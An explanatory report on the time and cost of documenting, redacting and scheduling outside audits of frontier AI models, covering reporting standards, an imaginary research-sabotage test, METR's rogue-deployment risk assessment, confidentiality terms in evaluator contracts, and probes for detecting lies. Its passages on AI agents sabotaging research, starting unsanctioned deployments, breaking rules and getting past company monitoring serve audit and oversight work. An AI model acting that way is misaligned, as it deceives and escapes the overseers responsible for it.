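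Staufer and colleagues designed audit cards, in which auditors explain their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and describe six topics, including who they are, what access they had and who paid them. Software fills in the 28 fields of Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards from run data, benchmark papers and model catalogues.

There are also two official documents. NIST's draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) builds on that draft and offers guidance to third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK.

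| Standard | Size | How existing reports scored | Stated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 criteria | No overall score published with the criteria | Should add little to the work of a rigorous test |
| Audit cards | 3 principles and 6 topics | 0.86 out of 2, on average, for 20 reports | No hours given |
| Evaluation Cards | 28 fields | Median of 10.7% complete for 635 benchmarks | Software fills in nearly every field |
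| NIST draft | Three groups of practices | No scores | No hours given |
| International network | Guidance from first objective to debugging | No scores | Priorities for small teams left open |

None of the five is a standard for alignment audits. NIST and the network cover automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and the network explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. STREAM started with chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to other subjects would be relatively straightforward. Most of its criteria would suit the imaginary sabotage test with few changes.

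### Details that a team can copy

Published results often omit details that take very little work to provide. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9%. None of the results for AI agents included a plan for the test or the limits on the agent's work.

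A team that uses Inspect can copy such settings from its log in a minute or two. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both developers and outside evaluators, developers had filled in none of the basic settings and outside evaluators had filled in 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues draw on leaderboards and shared databases, so they could count a setting as missing if a developer disclosed it only in a long PDF, though a reader who consulted the same sources would also have trouble finding it.

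The network's list of things to record is longer, but a team can copy most of it too. It includes the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, and full logs for both the tested model and any AI grader. Evaluators should also label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. The label takes seconds to add at the time, and without it a team may later have to open dozens of files to work out which belong in the results.

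Some figures need a calculation but no extra testing. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly might be no better. For the imaginary team's three confirmed cases of sabotage in 300 runs, the same kind of calculation gives a range of 0.3% to 2.9%. Software can calculate this range instantly, and readers learn much more from it than from "1%".

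The two weakest topics in the audit card survey, access and integrity, cover mostly facts the auditor already knows, such as how many days the team had and who paid for the work. Staufer and colleagues gave full marks for disclosing even unflattering facts, so an auditor who stated that nobody had reviewed the audit, and explained why, would score 2 out of 2 for review. METR's report on o1-preview averaged 0.78 across the nine headings, and the best of the 20 reports, Google's paper on Gemini 1.5, averaged 1.44. A few sentences could have raised either score, if no contract prevented the disclosures.

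### Paragraphs that need judgement

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for each criterion, and the lengths give some idea of the work involved. Their example for the number of test questions is 28 words, and their example for what a score would mean is about 130. In the longer example, undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory test. A model scoring below 60% would probably lack expert-level skill, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model had the skill. The example also includes a caveat that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would not require.

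The 130-word paragraph takes a few minutes to type, but the team first has to agree on the threshold, decide how much the undergraduate comparison proves, and identify the test's main weakness. A team that settled these points in a registered plan can copy the paragraph from it. Otherwise, the team may have to discuss them on the last afternoon of the testing window, after seeing the results.

McCaslin and colleagues also want a report to give its overall conclusions, the evidence that would disprove those conclusions, predictions about the near future, and any notable disagreements over what the results mean. Reports often omit this kind of statement. In the audit card survey, eight of the 20 reports stated no assumptions. Eighteen discussed limitations, but ten of those did so only briefly, usually without connecting a limitation to a specific choice of method.

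Elicitation requires more of this writing than any other part of a test because evaluators may try dozens of prompts and settings. The international network asks them to record each change, why they made it, and how it affected the results. If the imaginary team made 40 changes and spent three minutes on each note, the notes would take two hours.

The network also suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final result, which reduces precision rather than adding staff hours. With a 100-question test, that leaves 20 to 30 scored questions. A model that got 21 of 25 right would score 84%, but the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 94%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a team with a very large set of questions could set aside a smaller share for tuning.

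### Sentences that need new experiments

A short statement in a report can take more work than the rest of the text. In one STREAM example, three experts with doctorates in microbiology check an AI grader by marking 192 of its 1,920 responses. In another, human graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that rate, the check would take 77 hours if each expert marked all 192 responses, but the team could report it in 50 words.

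Human baselines take at least as much work. The team has to recruit people with the right expertise, give them conditions similar to the model's, and mark their answers. Ten experts who spent ten minutes on each of 48 questions would need 80 hours in total, not counting recruitment. The comparison might still be poor. *Position* reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

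For many alignment tests, a human baseline would make little sense. For example, few readers want to know how often human researchers would sabotage their employer's safety research in a simulation. Under STREAM, an evaluator can instead explain why a human baseline would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison, such as an older model. An evaluator who did not check an AI grader against people can also get full credit by briefly explaining why not.

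This flexibility makes STREAM practical in a short testing window. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including people at AI companies, and tried not to require much more effort than a rigorous evaluation already takes. They hope a checklist and a three-page template might even save time. But STREAM scores, like the audit card scores, measure only disclosure.

### One entry, filled in

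Twenty-two criteria adapted from STREAM would apply to the imaginary sabotage test, and the table lists nine of them. The times are rough assumptions and cover one person's work unless the table gives a different number of people.

| Criterion | Entry | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Third checkpoint, reasoning on, same system prompt throughout. The released model may differ. | Copy from the log: 3 minutes |
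| Number of runs | 300 scored runs. The team discarded 100 earlier runs after changing the simulated user's instructions. | Copy from the logs: 3 minutes |
| Result | Sabotage in 3 of 300 runs, or 1% (95% interval 0.3% to 2.9%). | Copy and calculate: 3 minutes |
| Meaning of the score | One confirmed case shows that the model can sabotage research. No cases would have been weak reassurance, because the model may recognise the test. | Judgement: 30 minutes |
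| Overall conclusion | The model sometimes sabotages simulated research. The test does not show how often it would do so in real work. | Judgement: 30 minutes |
| Disagreements | One of the two readers thought the third case might have been an honest mistake. | Judgement: 30 minutes |
| Check on the AI grader | Two people read the 14 flagged runs and rejected 11. Nobody read the other 286, so the number of missed cases is unknown. | To read 20 unflagged runs: 13 hours |
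| Other conditions | The team did not test the model with reasoning off. | To test it: 300 new runs and about 19 hours of reading by two people |
| Comparison | None yet. The natural comparison is the developer's previous model. | To test it: another 300 runs and about 19 hours, unless the team has old results |

The reading times are based on the earlier assumption of 40 minutes per transcript. The last two estimates assume that the grader would again flag 14 runs and that two people would read them all.

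Of the full 22 criteria, ten need only copying or a simple calculation, nine need judgement, and three may need new experiments. At three minutes for each of the first ten and half an hour for each of the nine, the team would need five hours, about 5% of its 96 working hours with the model. It could write five of the nine judgement items before access begins, including the explanation of what a score would mean, leaving two and a half hours of writing for the access period. Doing the extra work for all three remaining criteria would add about 51 hours, more than half the time available.

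The five hours don't include review by colleagues and by the developer, so the true figure would be higher. The estimate also applies only to a team that kept logs and notes as it worked. A team without them would need to reconstruct the missing details, and might not be able to.

### Which items come first?

None of the official documents tells a small team what to leave out. The international network acknowledges that third-party evaluators may lack the resources to do everything, but calls it an open question which items they should prioritise. It also has not decided whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. NIST asked for public comments, due by 31 March 2026, on the relative importance of its draft practices, which suggests it had not settled on a ranking either.

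Gringras and Salahshoor propose an order of priority, although for academic papers. Their checklist has 13 items, and they want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks the three most basic ones. The other ten apply only where relevant. The three basic items take about two sentences to report, which is one of the few specific estimates anyone has given of the work a reporting standard requires.

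Evals-consensus, a broader attempt to agree on priorities, began in early 2026. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project, which uses the Delphi method, in which participants rate proposals separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own over further rounds. The organisers registered the protocol in advance and invited people from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. Such a study can establish which practices experts consider essential, but a team with three days could use the list to plan its time only if participants also estimated the hours each practice takes.

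Until someone does that, evaluators can base the length of a report on the decision it will inform. UK AISI passes on the network's advice to start with lightweight tests, look deeper if they find a signal, and state the limitations clearly in any report. For example, the imaginary team could publish a two-page account of a test that found nothing and write at length only about the three cases of sabotage. It would have to report both, or readers would see only the alarming results.

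### Thirteen weeks for METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* shows how much work a full report can take when it covers whole companies. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust.

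The work began well before METR had access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, already lists an industry-wide risk assessment among its aims. METR also needed contracts with four competing companies, and an outside law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised it on the project's structure and the negotiations.

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and provided non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, made minor edits in response to their comments, and published the report on 19 May.

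Testing access lasted four weeks, and publication took another nine. Those nine weeks include approvals and redactions, and probably some analysis, so they don't measure writing time. They do suggest that a team planning a full report may still have much of its work left when access ends.

METR couldn't have compiled most of the evidence in its *Progress Report* (2026) from run logs. The report draws on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To judge whether agents would attempt harmful actions, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It put little weight on benchmarks that measure a model's tendencies or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Someone had to find and check each incident, then judge how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had exceeded its instructions.

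METR does not seem to have published the total hours. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* names Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra as the project's leaders. As a rough guide, if both had worked on it 40 hours a week from the start of the window to publication, they would have spent 1,040 hours in total, almost 11 times what the imaginary team has in its window. That leaves out everyone else at METR, the lawyers and the companies' staff. It also leaves out the three weeks a METR researcher spent inside Anthropic testing whether an AI agent could get past the company's monitoring. Anthropic had started that collaboration separately, but METR used the results.

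In return, METR says it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It designed the process to repeat periodically instead of before each release, so it could spread some preparation over several reports. The second round, from August to October, presumably needed less time for contracts and planning, though METR would still have needed to collect new evidence.

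### Who does the work?

Developers do some of the work even when the report is credited to an outsider. METR thanked staff at all four companies for their "substantial effort" on a process that had no established template. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a smaller project, drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about one part of a risk report. If each answer took an hour to write and approve, Anthropic's staff would have spent more than 24 hours on them, while METR could have written the questions in an afternoon.

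A developer also has many more tests to report. At five hours each, a system card with 40 tests would take 200 hours. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to give its overall interpretation once for the whole card, which would save about two hours on every test after the first and cut the total to about 120 hours. They also recommend that a third-party evaluator write the parts it knows best, such as how it built the test. This saves the developer time and avoids mistakes in summarising the evaluator's methods.

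The same five hours are harder for a small evaluator to find. A large developer can ask someone who is not running the tests to fill in the template. In a four-person team with three days of access, whoever understands the results well enough to explain them is usually also needed to investigate the next suspicious transcript. Paying evaluators for a few days of writing after access ends would help, as long as the developer does not need the full report before release.

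AI can take over some of the writing. In the system that Reuel and colleagues built, an AI model combines information from benchmark papers and online repositories into a structured description, and software then checks it for factual consistency. They chose automation because filling in forms by hand duplicates work, and few evaluators have adopted such forms. One user described the time saved in reviewing results as "huge", but that helps the report's readers rather than its writers. Software also can't extract details that nobody published, so the median benchmark had the equivalent of only three of the 28 fields filled in.

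A person still has to check what the AI writes. Suppose a model drafts the imaginary team's entry in a minute, and the entry contains 60 facts. Checking them against the logs at two minutes each would take two hours, so the draft would save at most three of the five hours. An ordinary script would be better for copying the settings and scores, since it wouldn't reword them and the team can test it before the window opens.

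The judgement items are riskier to delegate. An AI model can write a sensible paragraph about the limits of the sabotage test, but it can't include one of the two readers' doubts about the third case unless that reader wrote them down. If the team accepts the draft without discussing it, the report will describe a judgement that nobody made. The team should not delegate the half hour it spends deciding what the result means.

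## What does confidentiality add to the cost?

Confidentiality makes an audit team spend hours on redaction and deprives readers of evidence the team has already collected. If the imaginary team wanted to publish all 300 transcripts of its sabotage test, one person would need 200 hours just to read them for secrets, about twice the team's working time with the model. The team could avoid most of that work by publishing only a report, but outsiders would then have much less to check.

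### Four kinds of secret

Developers want to protect trade secrets such as training methods, plans for unreleased products, and their models' raw reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. Both developers and governments worry about hazardous knowledge. It is most common in tests about weapons, but an alignment audit can also produce it, for example if an agent breaks into a company's systems and the transcript contains a working attack.

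Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If the questions leak into training data, a later model may recall the answers instead of working them out, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason. In alignment tests, a leak could also help later models recognise a scenario as a test.

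An evaluator can't easily hide its questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers outside testers "zero-data retention where needed", which means it does not store their prompts or the model's replies. The evaluator's run log may then be the only record of the test.

The fourth kind of secret is material that someone could demand in a lawsuit. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant wrote a report on what had gone wrong. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. Capital One argued that the report was protected because the bank had arranged the work through its lawyers. The court disagreed, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.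 A developer that routinely has its models audited before release might struggle to keep the audit records private for the same reason.

The table gives a rough idea of what each of the eight records would expose if the team published it without redaction.

| Record | Trade secrets | Hazardous knowledge | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped plan | Rarely | If it includes sample tasks | Yes |
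| Model version and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Run log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deviation log | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Notes from transcripts | If they quote raw reasoning | If they quote dangerous answers | Sometimes |
| Summary report | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Full public report | Sometimes | Sometimes | If it includes examples |
| Complete audit trail | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a lawsuit, the team could have to hand over all eight records, including those it never published. Redacting the public report would not prevent this, because a court can ask for the original. The most awkward records are likely to be candid notes, such as one that calls a transcript clear sabotage two days before the developer releases the model. But if the team avoided writing such notes, it would lose part of the evidence for its finding, and a court can penalize it for destroying them once a lawsuit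 is likely.

### What redaction takes and what it removes

The amount of redaction work depends mainly on how much raw material the team publishes. These times assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, as before.

| Material from the sabotage test | Length | Time for one person to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 transcripts | 3 million words | 200 hours |
| The 14 flagged transcripts | 140,000 words | 9 hours 20 minutes |
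| The 3 confirmed cases | 30,000 words | 2 hours |
| A ten-page report | 5,000 words | 20 minutes |

Deciding what to cut takes longer than reading, and the developer will want to check the material too. Using an AI model to search all 300 transcripts for likely secrets would cost about $24 at the prices assumed earlier. But if the model missed one, nobody could take the secret back after publication.

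METR and Redwood Research lost some evidence to redaction in their investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty excerpts for intellectual property reasons, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets to mark any part whose meaning it was unsure of.

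The exact words matter because much of the report is about why the agents acted as they did. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and readers can judge its excitement for themselves. In a paraphrased excerpt, an agent notes that other users' paths are in a cache and that this is important. If people disagreed about whether an agent knew it was breaking the rules and had only a paraphrase, they would have to rely on METR's interpretation.

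OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures related to the scale of the transcripts. Readers lose little without the full name, but the missing figures make it harder to estimate what a similar investigation would cost.

### The terms of METR's two reports

METR began both its Frontier Risk Report and its August report on OpenAI with a redaction summary statement, a sentence about whether the cuts removed anything important. In August, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each cut, and METR used the summary statement to tell readers whether any important cuts remained without an agreed description.

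The statement takes minutes to write once someone has judged the cuts, but it gives readers only the evaluator's opinion of them. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR explicitly noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that the report omits some interesting details supporting its main claims without telling readers. Counting the cuts by type, such as numbers and quotations, would take little extra work if the team kept a list as it went.

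The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of any of its non-public information. METR calls this a silent exit. The option probably made it easier to persuade companies to take part, but it also means readers cannot rule out that a company left after reading an unflattering private report, though there is no sign that any did.

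METR also discloses influences on its reports that a list of redactions would not show. It depends on good relations with the companies, and says this affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. While working on the August report, METR was also aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions in both reports.

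Better terms on one project may not carry over to the next. METR published the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 without needing the companies' approval, but it needed OpenAI's approval for its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who controls publication?

Evaluators have to negotiate these terms because the law often doesn't set them. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that even the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

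In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything from their work. It also treats all outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including the testers' own work based on them. Another makes the contract's terms confidential. The excerpts are illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

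Under such a contract, the imaginary team's entire run log would be confidential during the testing window. The rule would stop applying if the model was public by the proposed publication date. But the definition also covers unreleased versions and snapshots, so the log could remain confidential after the release if the team had tested a checkpoint that differed from the released model. The checkpoint's identifier, which takes seconds to record, could affect what the team is allowed to publish.

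According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators have set out their own conditions. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings, access and terms. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims and report publicly. Readers could then at least see which claim any missing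 evidence related to.

OpenAI had published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Under such terms, an evaluator can have full editorial control and still be unable to publish its evidence. In the sabotage test, for example, the team might have to replace "3 of 300 runs" with "some runs", and readers could no longer tell whether the rate was 1% or 20%.

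On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two main sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. One described proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about past dealings, said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property.

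Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while newer evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over whole reports, that it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

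Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. The sources said both companies had sought strict control until at least 5 October, but one source said Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

### The four agreements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are the most informative about confidentiality.

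Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms for conversations with OpenAI staff, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can say so. The rule could prevent mistakes based on casual remarks, and OpenAI would be more accountable for a formal statement that turned out to be false. But each attestation takes staff time on both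 sides, and Apollo may not have time to independently confirm every statement that OpenAI refuses to attest to.

Transluce has a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

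Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. METR's August report, written under different terms, described the behaviour of an unreleased model that was among those involved in the Hugging Face incident. Under Transluce's terms, METR would have had to leave those findings out.

The other two agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it does not provide the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

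### What the remedies cost

A team can keep its plan secret by registering it privately or publishing a hash commitment, which takes minutes. If it hopes to reuse the questions, it may not want to reveal the whole plan later. It can put the questions in one file and the scoring and stopping rules in another, hash each file with its own secret random string, and reveal only the rules after the audit. Outsiders can then check that the rules were set before the audit, but someone with permission to see the questions would have to check the question file.

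The team can also write a restricted report and a public version. It would do best to write the restricted report first, marking confidential passages along the way. For a ten-page report, the marking might take half an hour, and preparing and checking the public version another two hours. The developer's review would take more time. Both versions should use the same numbering, so that anyone who corrects a figure in one can find it in the other.

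A restricted report is useful only if someone with the power to act reads it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it could respond to evidence the public never sees, but outsiders could not check whether its response was adequate.

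Secure reading rooms let outsiders examine confidential records without taking copies away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes similar measures for evaluators working inside a developer, including supervision, separation from unrelated work, and limits on what they can take offsite. It argues that on-site work allows stronger security than remote access. METR and Redwood Research used a similar arrangement for their six days at OpenAI.

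There seems to be no published price for a reading room for AI audits, but the staff time is easy to estimate. An outsider would need a little over nine hours to read the 14 flagged transcripts, and an employee supervising throughout would need the same. Reading all 300 transcripts would take 400 hours of their combined time. The developer would also have to provide a secure computer and check the reader's notes. These costs are reasonable for a few disputed cases but hard to justify for every transcript of a routine test.

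Rules that bar auditors from working at two developers would also raise staffing costs. If an embedded version of the Frontier Risk Report covered all four companies at once, METR would need different people at each one. A large auditing firm could manage this more easily than a small non-profit.

Contract templates move much of the negotiation out of the testing window. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends them to avoid drafting agreements from scratch. It also recommends that developers have only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. A template could also set a deadline for redaction requests and say who settles disputes. Lawyers would have to agree on the first version, but later audits might need only new names, dates and models.

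None of these remedies prevents a court from demanding the records. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts allows disclosures that a court or the law requires, but the party making them must try to limit what it discloses and seek confidential treatment or a protective order. It must also let the other party take part in the proceedings. A small evaluator could therefore need lawyers even if nobody is suing it.

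### Can more testing replace deeper access?

If a developer refuses to share a model's internals, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how well this substitution works by varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power. At the lowest access level, the auditor saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind the answers, and then the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

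The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job with each combination of resources. They measured computing power by the probe's size. Then they looked for combinations that performed equally well. For instance, if an auditor with 100 queries and no internal access did as well as one with 40 queries and full access, the extra 60 queries would make up for the missing access.

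| Audit task | Models tested | Queries | Size of probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | More queries and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Deeper access, especially to early layers |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to the first hidden layer made available |

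The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, and more queries make an estimate of it more precise. If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. With two random queries per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 49 points, so the estimate is almost useless. With 50 per group, the standard error is about 10 points.

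In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. For example, an auditor might ask about a woman's loan application and get the model's decision on a man's. More queries were a poor substitute for access to the hidden layers. Access to the early layers helped most, perhaps because they are closest to the input and so show a switch most clearly.

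In detecting lies, the probe gained a lot from access to one hidden layer but little from access to the rest. More queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probe had not seen in training, deeper access did not always improve results, but more computing power still helped.

Alignment audits have more in common with the second and third tasks than with the first, so extra queries are unlikely to replace all internal access. But an auditor may not need every layer, and a developer could reveal less by sharing only one. The exact trade-off between queries and internal access would probably differ for a frontier model, since the classifiers were small and the researchers trained the probes on known correct answers. Another method might also do better than these probes with the same resources.

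Goyal and colleagues say their method could cover documentation and logs, but they did not include either among the resources they varied, so their results do not show how many new runs would make up for the excerpts missing from METR's public report.

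## When does documentation delay a release?

A team can usually avoid delaying the release if it writes its plan before it gets the model and publishes its full report after the launch, although a three-day window is tight even then. In the best-known delays of 2026, developers and governments held models back because of concerns about the models themselves. There seems to be no public case of a release being delayed for a report.

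### A formula for the delay

Suppose a team tests, writes and has its text reviewed, one step after another. The delay in working days is then:

delay = max(0, testing + in-window documentation + review − window)

In-window documentation is whatever the team writes between getting access and delivering its findings. The "max" keeps the delay from falling below zero, because finishing early doesn't bring the release forward. For example, three days of testing, one of writing and two of review take six days, which delays the release by one day if the window is five days and not at all if it is ten.

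The formula counts elapsed days, not staff hours. Sixteen hours of writing takes one person two days, but it takes four people half a day if they can divide it evenly. Steps can also overlap. If one person writes while the other three test, the writing adds nothing to the total, though the testing will probably take longer.

The UK AI Security Institute published estimates for parts of this formula in 2024, when it sorted its tests into three tiers.

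| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks for the tests |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks for the tests |

If "a few days" means three working days, the quality checks and reporting add between two and seven more, so they could take longer than the tests. UK AISI gave no total that included reporting for the two higher tiers. It also called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state, so they are a rough guide to what its staff could do in 2024. Better software may have shortened some of the work since then.

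A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a few days of testing can grow into several weeks. UK AISI did not know how often the light tests would miss something that a deeper test would find.

### Three windows and two schedules

The table applies the formula to a light test and a standard test, each under two schedules. In the first schedule, the team makes every record inside the window. In the second, it writes the plan before the window, delivers a short summary during it, and publishes the full report after release. All the durations are assumptions, chosen so that the light test under the first schedule falls within UK AISI's range of one to two weeks.

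| Working days | Light test, all records inside | Light test, plan earlier and report later | Standard test, all records inside | Standard test, plan earlier and report later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tests | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Review | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **22** | **12** |
| Delay with a three-day window | 5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
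| Delay with a one-week window | 3 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Delay with a four-week window | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With one week of access, the light test causes no delay if the team writes the plan and the full report outside that week. With four weeks, it causes no delay even if the team finishes everything before release. The standard test needs four weeks of access, and the team would still overrun by two days if it tried to finish everything before release.

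Some of these delays come mostly from testing. The standard test takes ten days, seven more than a three-day window allows. The summary and its review add the other two of the nine days in the table.

Developers don't usually move the release date to suit an evaluator, so the team is more likely to cut its testing. In a three-day window, it would spend two days on the light test instead of three. If it made every record inside the window, the plan, report and review would take five days and leave no time for testing.

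The team has the least control over the developer's review. Suppose the developer's lawyers take a week instead of half a day to approve the summary of a light test. The total rises from 4 days to 8.5, and with a one-week window, the delay rises from zero to 3.5 days. The team could keep testing while it waits, but the developer would have to review any new findings too. A contract that gives the developer one working day to check a summary would remove most of this risk.

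Developers can also ask for findings several days before launch, as OpenAI did with METR's preliminary results on GPT-5. The review can then take place during those days, and it delays the release only if it runs past the planned date.

### Records the law already requires

Three US states have passed laws with nearly identical rules for release day: California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Each covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add a national version. The European Union has a voluntary code.

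| Rules | By release day | On a separate schedule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A safety and security report to the EU's AI Office | Reports of serious incidents | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | A public report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | In force |
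| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with machine-readable summaries | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A similar public report, also machine-readable | Yearly audits and, for the largest developers, reports from a licensed verifier | Bill |

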